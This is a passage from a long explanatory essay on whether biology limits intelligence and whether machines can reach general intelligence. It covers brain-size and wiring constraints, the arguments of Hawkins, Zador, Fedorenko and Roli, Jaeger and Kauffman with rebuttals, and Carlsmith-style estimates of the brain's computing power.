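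The extra volume might not add much ability. Hofman estimates that modern humans are at about two-thirds of the maximum, which would leave room for an improvement of about half. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that the best brain size is about twice the present volume and that the human brain performs 20–30% below the best level. But Hofman's two-thirds figure comes from a curve of subcortical volume, and nobody has shown that intelligence rises and falls with that volume.

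Both estimates also assume that the design of the brain stays the same. Hofman acknowledges this and accepts that new structures could evolve. Evolution appears to have changed the design before. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that the volume of the cortex grows as about the 1.65 power of its number of neurons in rodents, but only as the 0.97 power in primates. Ten times as many neurons would therefore make a rodent cortex about 45 times as large, but a primate cortex only about nine times as large. Scientific American reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, so someone who knew only rodents could have used Hofman's method to conclude that a human brain was impossible.

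Whales are another reason to treat the figures as specific to primates. Karbowski gives the weight of a sperm whale's brain as about ten kilograms, which makes it larger than 8,750 cubic centimetres, the size at which Hofman calculates that neocortex would fill a primate's entire brain.

A brain might also improve without growing. Scientific American describes a 2014 study by Emiliano Santarnecchi, who found that people with shorter communication paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. This is only a correlation, and extra direct connections would take up space and use energy. Still, a model of brain size can't rule out better wiring in a brain of the same size. The evidence makes it plausible that evolution would get diminishing returns from enlarging the human brain, but it doesn't show that the brain is close to a limit on intelligence.

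### The costs of being an animal

Evolution favours a better brain only if the benefits to its owner outweigh the disadvantages. Luppi, Rosas and colleagues (2022) report in *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* that the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses 20–25% of its energy. Other primates spend about 8–10% of their energy on their brains, and most other mammals 3–5%. Human children also depend on adults for many years, which leaves them vulnerable but gives them time to learn. The birth canal that Kaura mentioned is another constraint, because the pelvis also has to work for walking upright.

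These constraints help explain why our brains aren't bigger, but some have changed. Great apes can spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel told Scientific American that our ancestors could support more neurons only because they learned to cook, which let them get far more energy from the same food.

Hofman doubts that energy, heat or birth sets the upper limit on brain size. He argues that the heart and blood vessels could evolve to supply a bigger brain, and that an adult brain could grow larger without a radical change in how it develops before and just after birth. Cochrane and colleagues calculate that heat alone would not be a serious constraint until the brain was at least ten times its present diameter.

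Psychologists have found that particular mental abilities have a different kind of drawback. Small chemical changes in the brain can improve memory or concentration, which raises the question of why these changes have not already evolved.

One reason for this view is that an ability can be too strong. Suppose a person is searching for something and finds less the longer they look in one place. After *t* seconds they have found 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), and moving to a new place takes five seconds. Their average yield per second is then (1 − e^(−0.6*t*)) / (*t* + 5), which is highest when they move on after about three seconds. Leaving after one second reduces the yield by about 28%, and staying for ten seconds reduces it by about 36%. A drag that made people concentrate for longer would help those who leave too early and harm those who already stay long enough. In 2005, Randall, Shneerson and File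 found a pattern of this kind with modafinil, a drug that increases alertness, which improved performance only among people with lower IQs.

Strengthening one ability can also weaken another. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man named Shereshevskii whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii had trouble remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression and found it hard to pick out the features that stayed the same.

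When two abilities compete and each gives diminishing returns, evolution should settle on a balance between them, where improving either one further would do more harm than good by weakening the other. But harm and benefit here mean effects on survival and reproduction under past conditions, so a balance that served our ancestors well could be far from the best one for mathematics. The argument also applies only to abilities that compete, and a change to the brain that made more resources available could improve both.

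### A ceiling for the whole universe

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), the writer James Miles argued for the boldest version of the view, that human intelligence is the highest that natural selection can produce anywhere. His argument has little to do with how brains are wired.

Miles says that clever animals are better at cheating one another, so they can cooperate only in small groups. Chimpanzees, for example, rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. This limit on cooperation keeps intelligence low in nearly every species. Humans overcame it through language, which the biologist John Maynard Smith counted among the eight major transitions in the history of life. People could then form groups of thousands or millions, held together by shared ideas instead of family ties.

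According to Miles, natural selection stopped acting on human intelligence at that point because culture now held groups together. He argues that any other species that made the same transition would stop there too, and concludes that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of around 100, however advanced their technology.

The weakest step in Miles's argument is the claim that culture ends selection. Culture can change which inherited differences affect how many children people have, without removing those differences. Dairy farming, for example, favoured people whose genes let them digest milk as adults. Even if selection for intelligence stopped in humans, other species might develop language and culture at a different level of ability. Humans are the only case Miles has, so he cannot tell whether that level is always the same.

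Miles's argument would not imply a limit on machine intelligence even if it were correct. He claims only that humans are the smartest beings the universe can produce "naturally". In his account, the limit exists because selection for intelligence stops, but AI developers can keep selecting more capable systems for as long as they like. Miles himself treats AGI as a possible danger because he thinks an artificial mind developed through competition would probably lack compassion.

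### From brains to other systems

The neuroscientists' calculations don't support the claim about all systems either. Cochrane and colleagues limit their conclusion to "current cellular carbon technology" and describe silicon computers as a new competitor whose capability is growing exponentially.

Part of the wiring argument also applies to machines. In any physical network, links take up space and signals take time to travel, so a larger machine has to use long-distance connections sparingly. But the size at which these constraints become serious depends on the components. Hofman's figure of 3,500 cubic centimetres comes from the proportions of primate brains, and the minimum width of an axon comes from the behaviour of ion channels. Machine components have different signal speeds and use different amounts of energy per computation, so a machine's limits have to be calculated separately.

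Evolution has not tried every arrangement of neurons, either. Jost (2021), in *Biology, geometry and information*, notes that bird brains are smaller and lighter than mammal brains and have a different structure, yet birds can be comparably intelligent. He asks whether a radically different design might do better than any that evolved. According to Scientific American, engineers can redesign a chip with new technology, whereas evolution has to modify existing brains.

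Simon Laughlin, who helped to calculate the minimum width of axons, doubts that even brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He told Scientific American that a "law of diminishing returns" is more likely. With diminishing returns, brains stop evolving to be larger once extra neurons would, on balance, reduce the number of offspring an animal has. Engineers can keep adding hardware for much longer if the improvement is worth the money.

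## The view that general intelligence requires a brain-like or living system

Machines don't have axons or skulls, so the limits that Hofman and Laughlin studied don't apply to them. But machines also lack much of what brains use to think, and some scientists doubt that they can become generally intelligent without it.

There are two arguments for this view. Some neuroscientists argue that today's AI lacks particular parts or processes of the brain, which engineers might one day add. Some theoretical biologists argue that only a living organism can be a general agent. If they are right, no program on an ordinary computer could be one, however closely it copied the brain.

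### Hawkins on columns, reference frames and movement

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who founded the brain-research company Numenta, set out a theory of the neocortex in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He builds on the work of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed that the neocortex has much the same structure whether it handles vision, touch or language. Mountcastle proposed that every part runs the same basic procedure, in units called cortical columns. Hawkins estimates that a human neocortex has about 150,000 columns.

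In Hawkins's theory, each column learns models of whole objects by using a reference frame, which gives every feature a location on the object, like the grid on a map. Suppose someone touches a coffee cup in the dark with one fingertip. The first touch reveals a curved surface, which could belong to many things. As the finger moves, a column combines each new sensation with the finger's new location, until only a cup fits. A whole hand is faster because many columns narrow the possibilities at once and converge on an object that fits all their sensations. Hawkins thinks columns handle abstract subjects in the same way, so that thinking about mathematics is a kind of movement through a space of ideas.

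Neuroscientists have found cells in older parts of the brain that track an animal's location, and Hawkins proposes that every cortical column contains something similar. The evidence for his proposal is weaker, and its extension to abstract thought is a conjecture.

Hawkins said that the AI of 2021 was not intelligent. He wrote that an intelligent machine must learn continuously, learn by moving, hold many models of the world and store its knowledge in reference frames. The movement can be virtual, such as following links on the web. He expects engineers to build such machines, so his claim is about how to achieve machine intelligence, not whether it is possible.

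A system that matched people across the full range of cognitive tasks without these features would refute the claim. Researchers would have to look inside the system to confirm that the features were absent, because a network might develop something like reference frames during training without anyone designing them.

### Zador on innate wiring

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks AI researchers expect too much from learning. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), he points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. They have no time to learn these skills by trial and error. Evolution selected genes that wire their brains to do these things, or to learn them very quickly.

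Zador shows with a calculation that the genes can't specify every connection in the brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Naming the targets of 10¹⁴ connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is too few by a factor of about 600,000. The genome must instead contain compact rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it favours simple circuits that work in many situations.

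Zador recommends that AI researchers look for innate circuits in animals, but he doesn't claim to have proved that learning from scratch must fail. If a network started with random connections and became generally capable, it would show that machines don't need innate wiring, though his account of animals could still be right. Zador also says that training an artificial network does some of what evolution did for animals. By that comparison, a large language model that has finished its main training doesn't start from scratch on a new task.

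In 2023 Zador and a large group of colleagues, including Hawkins, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, turned this advice into a research programme in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as well as the real animal does. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They argued that research on brains would speed up AI and that governments should pay for more of it. Rapid progress without much help from neuroscience would count against the first claim, but it would be hard to rule out that more help would have made progress even faster.

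### Fedorenko and colleagues on language and thought

*Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought*, a 2024 *Nature* article by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, is about people, but critics of language models often cite it.

Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what another person believes, even though brain damage has destroyed most of their ability to produce and understand language. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little during such tasks. There are also people who speak fluently but reason poorly. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude from such evidence that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kinds of thought that researchers have tested, though they accept that it makes people more capable by letting them pass on what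 they know.

Finding a kind of reasoning that people always lose when they lose language would refute the claim that reasoning does not require language. The word "primarily" in the title is harder to test because it also depends on why language evolved. The article's evidence on that point is indirect, such as the tendency of common words to be short, which makes communication efficient.

Benjamin Riley used the article to criticize AI companies in *Large Language Mistake*, a 2025 essay in The Verge. He argued that language is not the same as intelligence, so building larger language models won't produce general intelligence.

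The conclusion doesn't follow from the brain research. Fedorenko and colleagues showed that human reasoning doesn't depend on the brain's language areas, but a language model isn't a copy of those areas. Developers train it on text, which includes proofs, repair manuals and legal arguments. A model can get better at predicting the next line of a proof by getting better at working out what follows. Scans of human brains can't show whether a network learns to do this.

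Fedorenko addressed language models more directly in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), written with Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and others. They distinguished knowing the rules and patterns of a language from using it to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning and knowledge. They found the models of the time much better at the rules and patterns. They suggested that developers might close the gap with specialised training or by connecting a model to separate modules, so they too were describing a missing part that someone could supply.

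### The range of opinion among neuroscientists

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, asked nine researchers who had given seminars there what AI might be missing. It published their answers in March 2026 as *AI, embodiment and neuroscience*, though some were probably given earlier, since one researcher had recently seen *The Creator*, a 2023 film. Nine invited speakers can't represent the whole field, but their disagreements are useful.

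Matthew Whiteway of Columbia University thinks AI lacks "many fundamental features" for understanding its surroundings, and that putting networks in robots could help. Takaki Komiyama of the University of California, San Diego, points to a weakness in continual learning, the ability to learn new things without losing what was learned before. Networks trained for one task tend to forget it when they learn another. But his laboratory also found striking similarities between a mouse brain learning a task and an AI agent trained on a very similar task. Timothy Dunn of Duke University says AI already works more like the brain than people think, at least for some kinds of information processing. He describes a study in which an artificial network and a brain responded so similarly to the same images that a simple mathematical transformation turned one set of responses into the other.

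Jianhua Cang of the University of Virginia compares AI to an aeroplane, which carries people across oceans better than any bird could but doesn't fly as birds do. Zador drew a different lesson from the same comparison in 2019. Nobody needed aeroplanes to do everything a bird does, such as diving into water to catch fish, whereas researchers want AI to match the whole range of human abilities.

Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London comes closest to saying that AI lacks something only animals have. He says crows and mice have purposes, while computers "lack inherent goals or agency". But he also thinks an AI in a realistic enough digital world might find a purpose there and might not need a body. None of the nine says machines can never be generally intelligent.

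### The argument that only organisms can find new uses for things

The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the theoretical biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a stronger claim. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), they argue that no system equivalent to a universal Turing machine can achieve AGI. A universal Turing machine is a mathematical model of step-by-step calculation that can, in principle, run any program an ordinary computer can, so their claim covers every AI system on ordinary hardware, including those that control robots.

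The argument begins with affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that the surroundings offer to an agent with particular goals. A step is an opportunity for someone who wants to climb, and a locked door is an obstacle for someone who wants to go in. Roli and colleagues say that general intelligence includes setting goals, using common sense and coping with ambiguous situations, all of which depend on noticing new affordances. Their main example is improvised repair. A person might plug a leaking ceiling with a cork wrapped in a waxed rag and hold it there with tape, although nobody made these things for that purpose.

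They next claim that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block is made to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts. In their view, a complete list is impossible even if the number of uses is finite, because each use depends on who has the object and what they want, and one use doesn't logically imply another. For example, we can't deduce that an engine block can crack coconuts from the fact that it can hold down paper.

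In the last step, Roli and colleagues argue that every algorithm works by deduction from a fixed stock of categories and rules, which they call its ontology. A planning program could work out how to open a coconut with an engine block, but only if it already had the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such corners breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. They compare a program to a box of Lego bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, all determined by their shapes. If a child also has sticky tape and a knife, nobody can say in advance what the possibilities are. They conclude that, since the uses of objects can't all be listed, no algorithm can find them all, and that organisms do things no algorithm can.

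Roli and colleagues argue that a robot couldn't reliably get round this problem by trial and error. They imagine one that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it has no way to tell that "hard and sharp" will be useful and "moved to the left" won't. If the solution takes several steps and none brings a visible improvement, the robot has nothing to guide its search, and success would be "blind luck".

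### Organisational closure and goals

Roli and colleagues trace the difference to how living things are organised. Their central idea is organisational closure, which Jaeger (2026), in *The Cyborg Myth*, explains with three processes in a cell:

- Enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, help to build chains of amino acids.
- The chains fold into working proteins, but only if the acidity and the concentrations of various chemicals inside the cell are right.
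- The cell's membrane keeps those conditions right by using pumps and channels, which are themselves folded proteins.

Each process depends on what the others make or maintain. The cell takes in food and energy, but it makes its own machinery for using them. A candle flame also keeps itself going by burning fuel, but it doesn't make the wick.

Roli and colleagues think goals begin with self-maintenance. A cell exists only as long as it keeps working to maintain itself, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison because its ancestors survived by doing so. This counts as a goal even if the bacterium has no consciousness or thoughts. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) contrasts living things with a program, which people can store, delete and reload without affecting how well it works. Nothing is at stake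 for the program, so in Jaeger's view it has no goals of its own. Without goals it has no affordances and can't tell what is relevant.

Jaeger gives another reason why computers can't have organisational closure. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run any program. In a cell, genes contain instructions for proteins, and some of those proteins read the genes, so the two can't be separated. He considers software that controls a factory for making its own hardware. Someone would have to make the factory's machines, he says, and the machines that made those, so at some point people would have to supply the design from outside.

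But a cell inherits working machinery from its parent cell, and a factory could inherit machines from an earlier factory in the same way. If a factory could make every part it needed, the regress would end there, as it does in cells. Nobody has built such a factory, and doing so is a serious engineering problem, but Jaeger hasn't shown that it is impossible. He allows that living systems could have a very different chemistry from ours, though he thinks metal and silicon are probably too rigid.

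Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, restate the argument as one about relevance. They borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world because the rules define every legal move. An animal in a forest lives in a large world, where cues are scarce and misleading and nobody has defined the problem. The animal has to pick out what matters before it can solve a problem. They call this relevance realisation and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it, because an organism's goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another.

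### How Roli and colleagues answer objections

Roli and colleagues expect the objection that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, finds patterns nobody described to it. They reply that the designers still determine which patterns it can find by choosing the data and the measure of success. Jaeger and colleagues argue similarly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. They say the system's "wanting" is only a metaphor because people choose the rewards.

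Programs also surprise the people who write them. Roli and colleagues reply that this happens because people can follow only so much of the calculation, and that the program still determines the result.

They are more sympathetic to the objection that technology may change. Their claim applies only to the "current algorithmic frame", and they suggest that engineers could one day build robots from living cells. Jaeger predicted in 2023 that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

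They call it a quite serious objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation of an agent from a real one, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their theory explains more about organisms, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a good reason to use the theory in biology, but it doesn't help predict what the imitation can't do.

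### Whether an algorithm can find a use that nobody listed

Even if nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, an algorithm could still find a new one unless it had to choose from a list of uses. A robot can choose from movements instead. An arm with seven joints, each of which can make ten different movements at every step, has 10⁷ options per step and 10⁷⁰⁰ possible sequences over 100 steps. The engineer has defined all of these sequences without knowing what any of them is good for. If the arm is strong enough, some of them will crack a coconut on an engine block, whether or not the program has a category for coconuts.

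The same is true of people. We have a fixed set of muscles, and every improvised repair is a series of muscle movements. The program doesn't have to include the tape and the knife in the Lego example either, because they are in the world, which determines what happens when the robot uses them.

Twenty years before the paper, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which an algorithm found a use in this way, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a set of designs at random and keeps those that score best, to connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Some of the successful circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them instead of producing the signal themselves, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as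 an aerial. The program had no category for radio waves or aerials, and its result depended on what else was in the room as well as on its code.

Roli and colleagues are right that a long improvisation is harder to find. Suppose a solution takes three steps, a blind guess at each has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and nothing shows progress until the end. Finding the solution would take an average of 100³, or a million, attempts. If experience with other objects improves the odds to 1 in 5 at each step, the average falls to 5³, or 125. The same calculation applies to animals and people, who also rely on what they or their ancestors have learned. Improvisation is therefore difficult for a robot that knows very little, but not impossible for one that has learned a lot.

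Roli and colleagues say that a use doesn't count as new if the robot's programmers supplied the knowledge needed to find it. They might extend this to a use the robot could work out from what it had learned. But the same standard should disqualify a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block, because that person also knows that coconuts break and that hard corners break things. We would then have no example of anyone discovering a new affordance.

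The claim that all algorithms work by deduction confuses two levels of description. Each step of a program follows from its instructions and input, but the program as a whole can still produce a guess about the world that goes beyond its evidence, such as a weather forecast. Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's inputs determine its outputs entirely, so its history plays no part. That is wrong for a trained network, because its outputs also depend on connection strengths that its training shaped.

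Alan Turing answered an early version of the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Some people had concluded that a person can't be a machine because nobody can write down rules for what a person should do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. Turing agreed that nobody could write such rules, but he distinguished them from the laws of nature that describe how a person's body behaves. The lack of a complete set of rules doesn't show that there are no such laws. Even a simple machine can behave in ways that an observer can't predict. Turing had written a small program that answered one number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from those it had already given.

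The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport makes a related distinction in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), a review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In that book, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no mathematics can model a system as complex as the brain. Rapaport replies that they show only that nobody knows how to model one now. Showing that a computation is impossible takes a proof, like Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport also asks why AGI would need a perfect model, since people act on incomplete models of the world and make mistakes, and a machine could do the same and be just as capable.

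Roli and colleagues appeal to a proof by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that organisms have "no largest model". They take this to mean that any formal model of an organism will leave out some of its possible behaviour. They compare it to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. But they add that mathematicians rarely run into such statements, and that a model can always be extended to cover a behaviour it left out. An AI system could have gaps of this kind and still do everything that people do at work.

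### Whether ability requires goals of one's own

The evolved radio also shows that a system can find at least some affordances when its goal comes from someone else. Bird and Layzell set the goal of making an oscillator, and the algorithm, which had no goals of its own, still found a new use for a circuit board.

People often use their intelligence to pursue other people's goals. A lawyer may not care who wins a case and still find an argument that nobody has thought of. An organism's most basic goals also come from outside it in one sense, because natural selection produced them. Unlike a program, though, a bacterium benefits from meeting its goals and can die if it fails. That difference may matter for whether a program can have interests or experiences, but like Deery's point about survival needs, it gives no reason to expect a limit on how well a program solves problems.

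Jaeger's best reply is that some tasks consist of deciding what to do. A scientist has to choose which question is worth years of work, and a manager has to notice a problem that nobody has reported. He calls this ability judgement. In *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (2026), an interview for the neuroscience and AI podcast Brain Inspired, he accepts that current AI shows "plenty of intelligent behavior" if intelligence means solving problems. But he says it lacks judgement because nothing is good or bad for it, and he expects companies that replace staff with AI to discover this. He thinks a device with judgement is possible, but says it would need a radically different design and is very far off.

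Jaeger's prediction about companies can be tested. An employer can give an AI system a broad aim, such as making a product safer, and see whether it finds the problems that an experienced person would find. The employer would set the aim, as employers do for most employees. If AI systems kept failing at this while improving at everything else, his argument would gain support.

Elsewhere in the interview he says that his case doesn't rest on experiments, because judgement is logically inconsistent with the way computers are designed. The biologist Michael Levin disagrees with that approach. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin (2026) puts living and non-living systems on one spectrum and says that only experiments can reveal what each can do. An experiment could find judgement in a machine if judgement means choosing well. Defining it as choosing for the sake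 of one's own survival rules out today's computers, but an employer can't use that definition to predict which jobs they will do badly.

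## The view that the brain shows what machines can do and how much computing it takes

The human brain is a physical object with general intelligence. An adult brain weighs about 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), and it runs on about 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. The laws of physics must therefore allow general intelligence in something that is that small and uses that little power. Some forecasters also use the brain to estimate how much computing a machine would need to do what it does.

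### How far the existence proof reaches

The argument doesn't depend on human minds being truly general, which Kelly denies, as do Goldfeder and colleagues. The definition of AGI requires the abilities people have, so people meet it however specialised their minds are.

The proof covers only brains. Extending it to computers requires a second premise, that a computer can turn the same inputs into the same outputs as a brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, assumes this without defending it. He notes that the assumption is common among scientists, though some dispute it. Roli and colleagues are among those who do. The main reason to accept it is that computers can simulate many physical systems, and the brain is a physical system.

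But a simulation that is possible in principle can still be impractical. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain down to the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A practical machine would have to leave out nearly all of that molecular detail.

The proof also gives little information about how hard the engineering is. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. He doesn't think a shortage of computing power was the main obstacle.

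The human brain does not show that a machine can learn everything from scratch, because every human brain starts with the innate structure that Zador describes.

The proof also covers only abilities up to the human level. People who expect machines to surpass humans usually add a separate argument, that engineers are free of many constraints on evolution.

### From Moravec's retina to Carlsmith's report

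In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He treated the retina as a device for detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, a computer needed about 100 calculations for each detection. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres, and he allowed ten detections a second for each fibre. That makes 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that the whole brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

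In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used simulations of hearing and the cerebellum to estimate that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Moravec and Kurzweil used such estimates to forecast when computers would match the brain. Critics replied that hardware is no use without the right software. Both men accepted this and gave separate reasons for expecting the software to be developed.

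AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists other published estimates, which range from 10¹² to 10²⁸. They differ partly because researchers were answering different questions. A program that does what a brain does could need far less computing than a simulation of the brain's cells, which needs less than a simulation of its molecules.

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to planning a brick bridge when there is only one other bridge across the river. Counting the bricks in the existing bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

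An estimate of how much computing power is enough to match a person is hard to refute by experiment. If a computer with that much power fails, its software may be at fault. If a much smaller computer succeeds, the estimated amount was still enough, though more than necessary.

### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain does. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its axon. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. The basic estimate multiplies three numbers:

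FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spike per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, so a tenfold increase in any of these numbers raises the estimate tenfold.

| Assumptions | Synapses | Updates per second at each synapse | FLOP per update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
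| Values in between | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| All three inputs high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| High, and neurons fire ten times as often | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 100 | 10¹⁸ |
| High, and every synapse needs an update each millisecond | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 100 | 10²⁰ |

The number of synapses in the human brain is uncertain by about a factor of ten. Researchers can see synapses only with an electron microscope, and the tissue starts to decay soon after death. The best count is for the neocortex, which has about 164 trillion, give or take 17%, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

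Many earlier authors assumed an average firing rate of 10 or even 100 spikes a second, which is more than the brain's energy supply allows. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) puts that threshold at 3.1 spikes a second. Recordings from human brains often show average rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, but electrodes may miss many neurons that rarely fire. The energy calculations are therefore a better guide to the average, and even 4 spikes a second would only quadruple Carlsmith's highest figure.

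The computation needed per spike is harder to estimate because it depends on what the spike does. If a spike only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, a computer can model it with one addition. In reality, its effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP includes some margin for other complications.

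Synapses also change in strength as the brain learns. A simple rule that adjusts a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side might take three to five FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Carlsmith thinks 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover learning as well. But nobody knows what rule the brain uses, and he counts this among the method's largest uncertainties.

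Estimates based on counting spikes assume that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving, which is most of the time. The table's last row is instead based on updating every synapse at every time step, as many brain simulations do. With one-millisecond steps, this raises the highest estimate a thousandfold. The extra updates are unnecessary if nothing relevant happens at a synapse between spikes, but some may be needed if slow chemical changes there affect what the brain does next.

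### What a single neuron computes

A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. Modeling 10¹¹ neurons as simple units like those in artificial networks, updated every ten milliseconds, would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified model of a spiking neuron takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged atoms through the membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron for every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary.

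Many neuroscientists object that simple models ignore the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and produce spikes of their own. In one set of measurements in living animals, the dendrites had five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project and now runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computing they can add. A neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and then applies one ten-FLOP operation would use 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendrites each sum 100 of those inputs and apply their own ten-FLOP operation, and the cell body then does the same with the ten results, the total is 10 × 110 + 20 = 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more.

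This saving disappears if the model skips inputs that receive no spike. If each input receives one spike a second, only about one of the 1,000 is active in any millisecond, so adding the inputs takes almost no computation and the ten dendrites account for most of the total. If each dendrite needs its ten FLOP every millisecond, 10¹¹ neurons need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is ten times Carlsmith's central figure but within his range.

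*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020; revised version in *Neuron*, 2021) provides the most striking evidence for a higher number. The researchers fed varied patterns of input into a detailed computer model of one type of cortical neuron, then trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. An accurate match required seven layers. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough. *In the Spotlight*, published by their research centre, ELSC in Jerusalem, puts the matching network at about 600 to 900 of the simple units that artificial networks use.

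Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Modeling each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons with one such network would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about two million times his central figure.

There are several reasons to think this is too high. The network imitates a computer model, not a living neuron, and Beniaguev and colleagues accept that a smaller network might be enough. They also trained it to reproduce the neuron's voltage and the timing of individual spikes, when the brain may need only the approximate rate of firing. And predicting a system can take a lot of computing even if the system itself does little that is useful. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work.

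Beniaguev and colleagues suggest a good test, which is to train a real cortical neuron to do something their network could do, such as telling handwritten digits apart. Success would be strong evidence that simple models miss most of what a neuron can compute. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

### Glia and slower chemical signals

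Cells other than neurons may also compute. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, and biologists long regarded glia mainly as support cells. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes track evidence that the fish's efforts are failing and then trigger a change in behaviour. If each glial cell needed as much computing as a neuron, including glia would at most double the estimate of the brain's computing. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which makes it unlikely that glia do most of the brain's computing.

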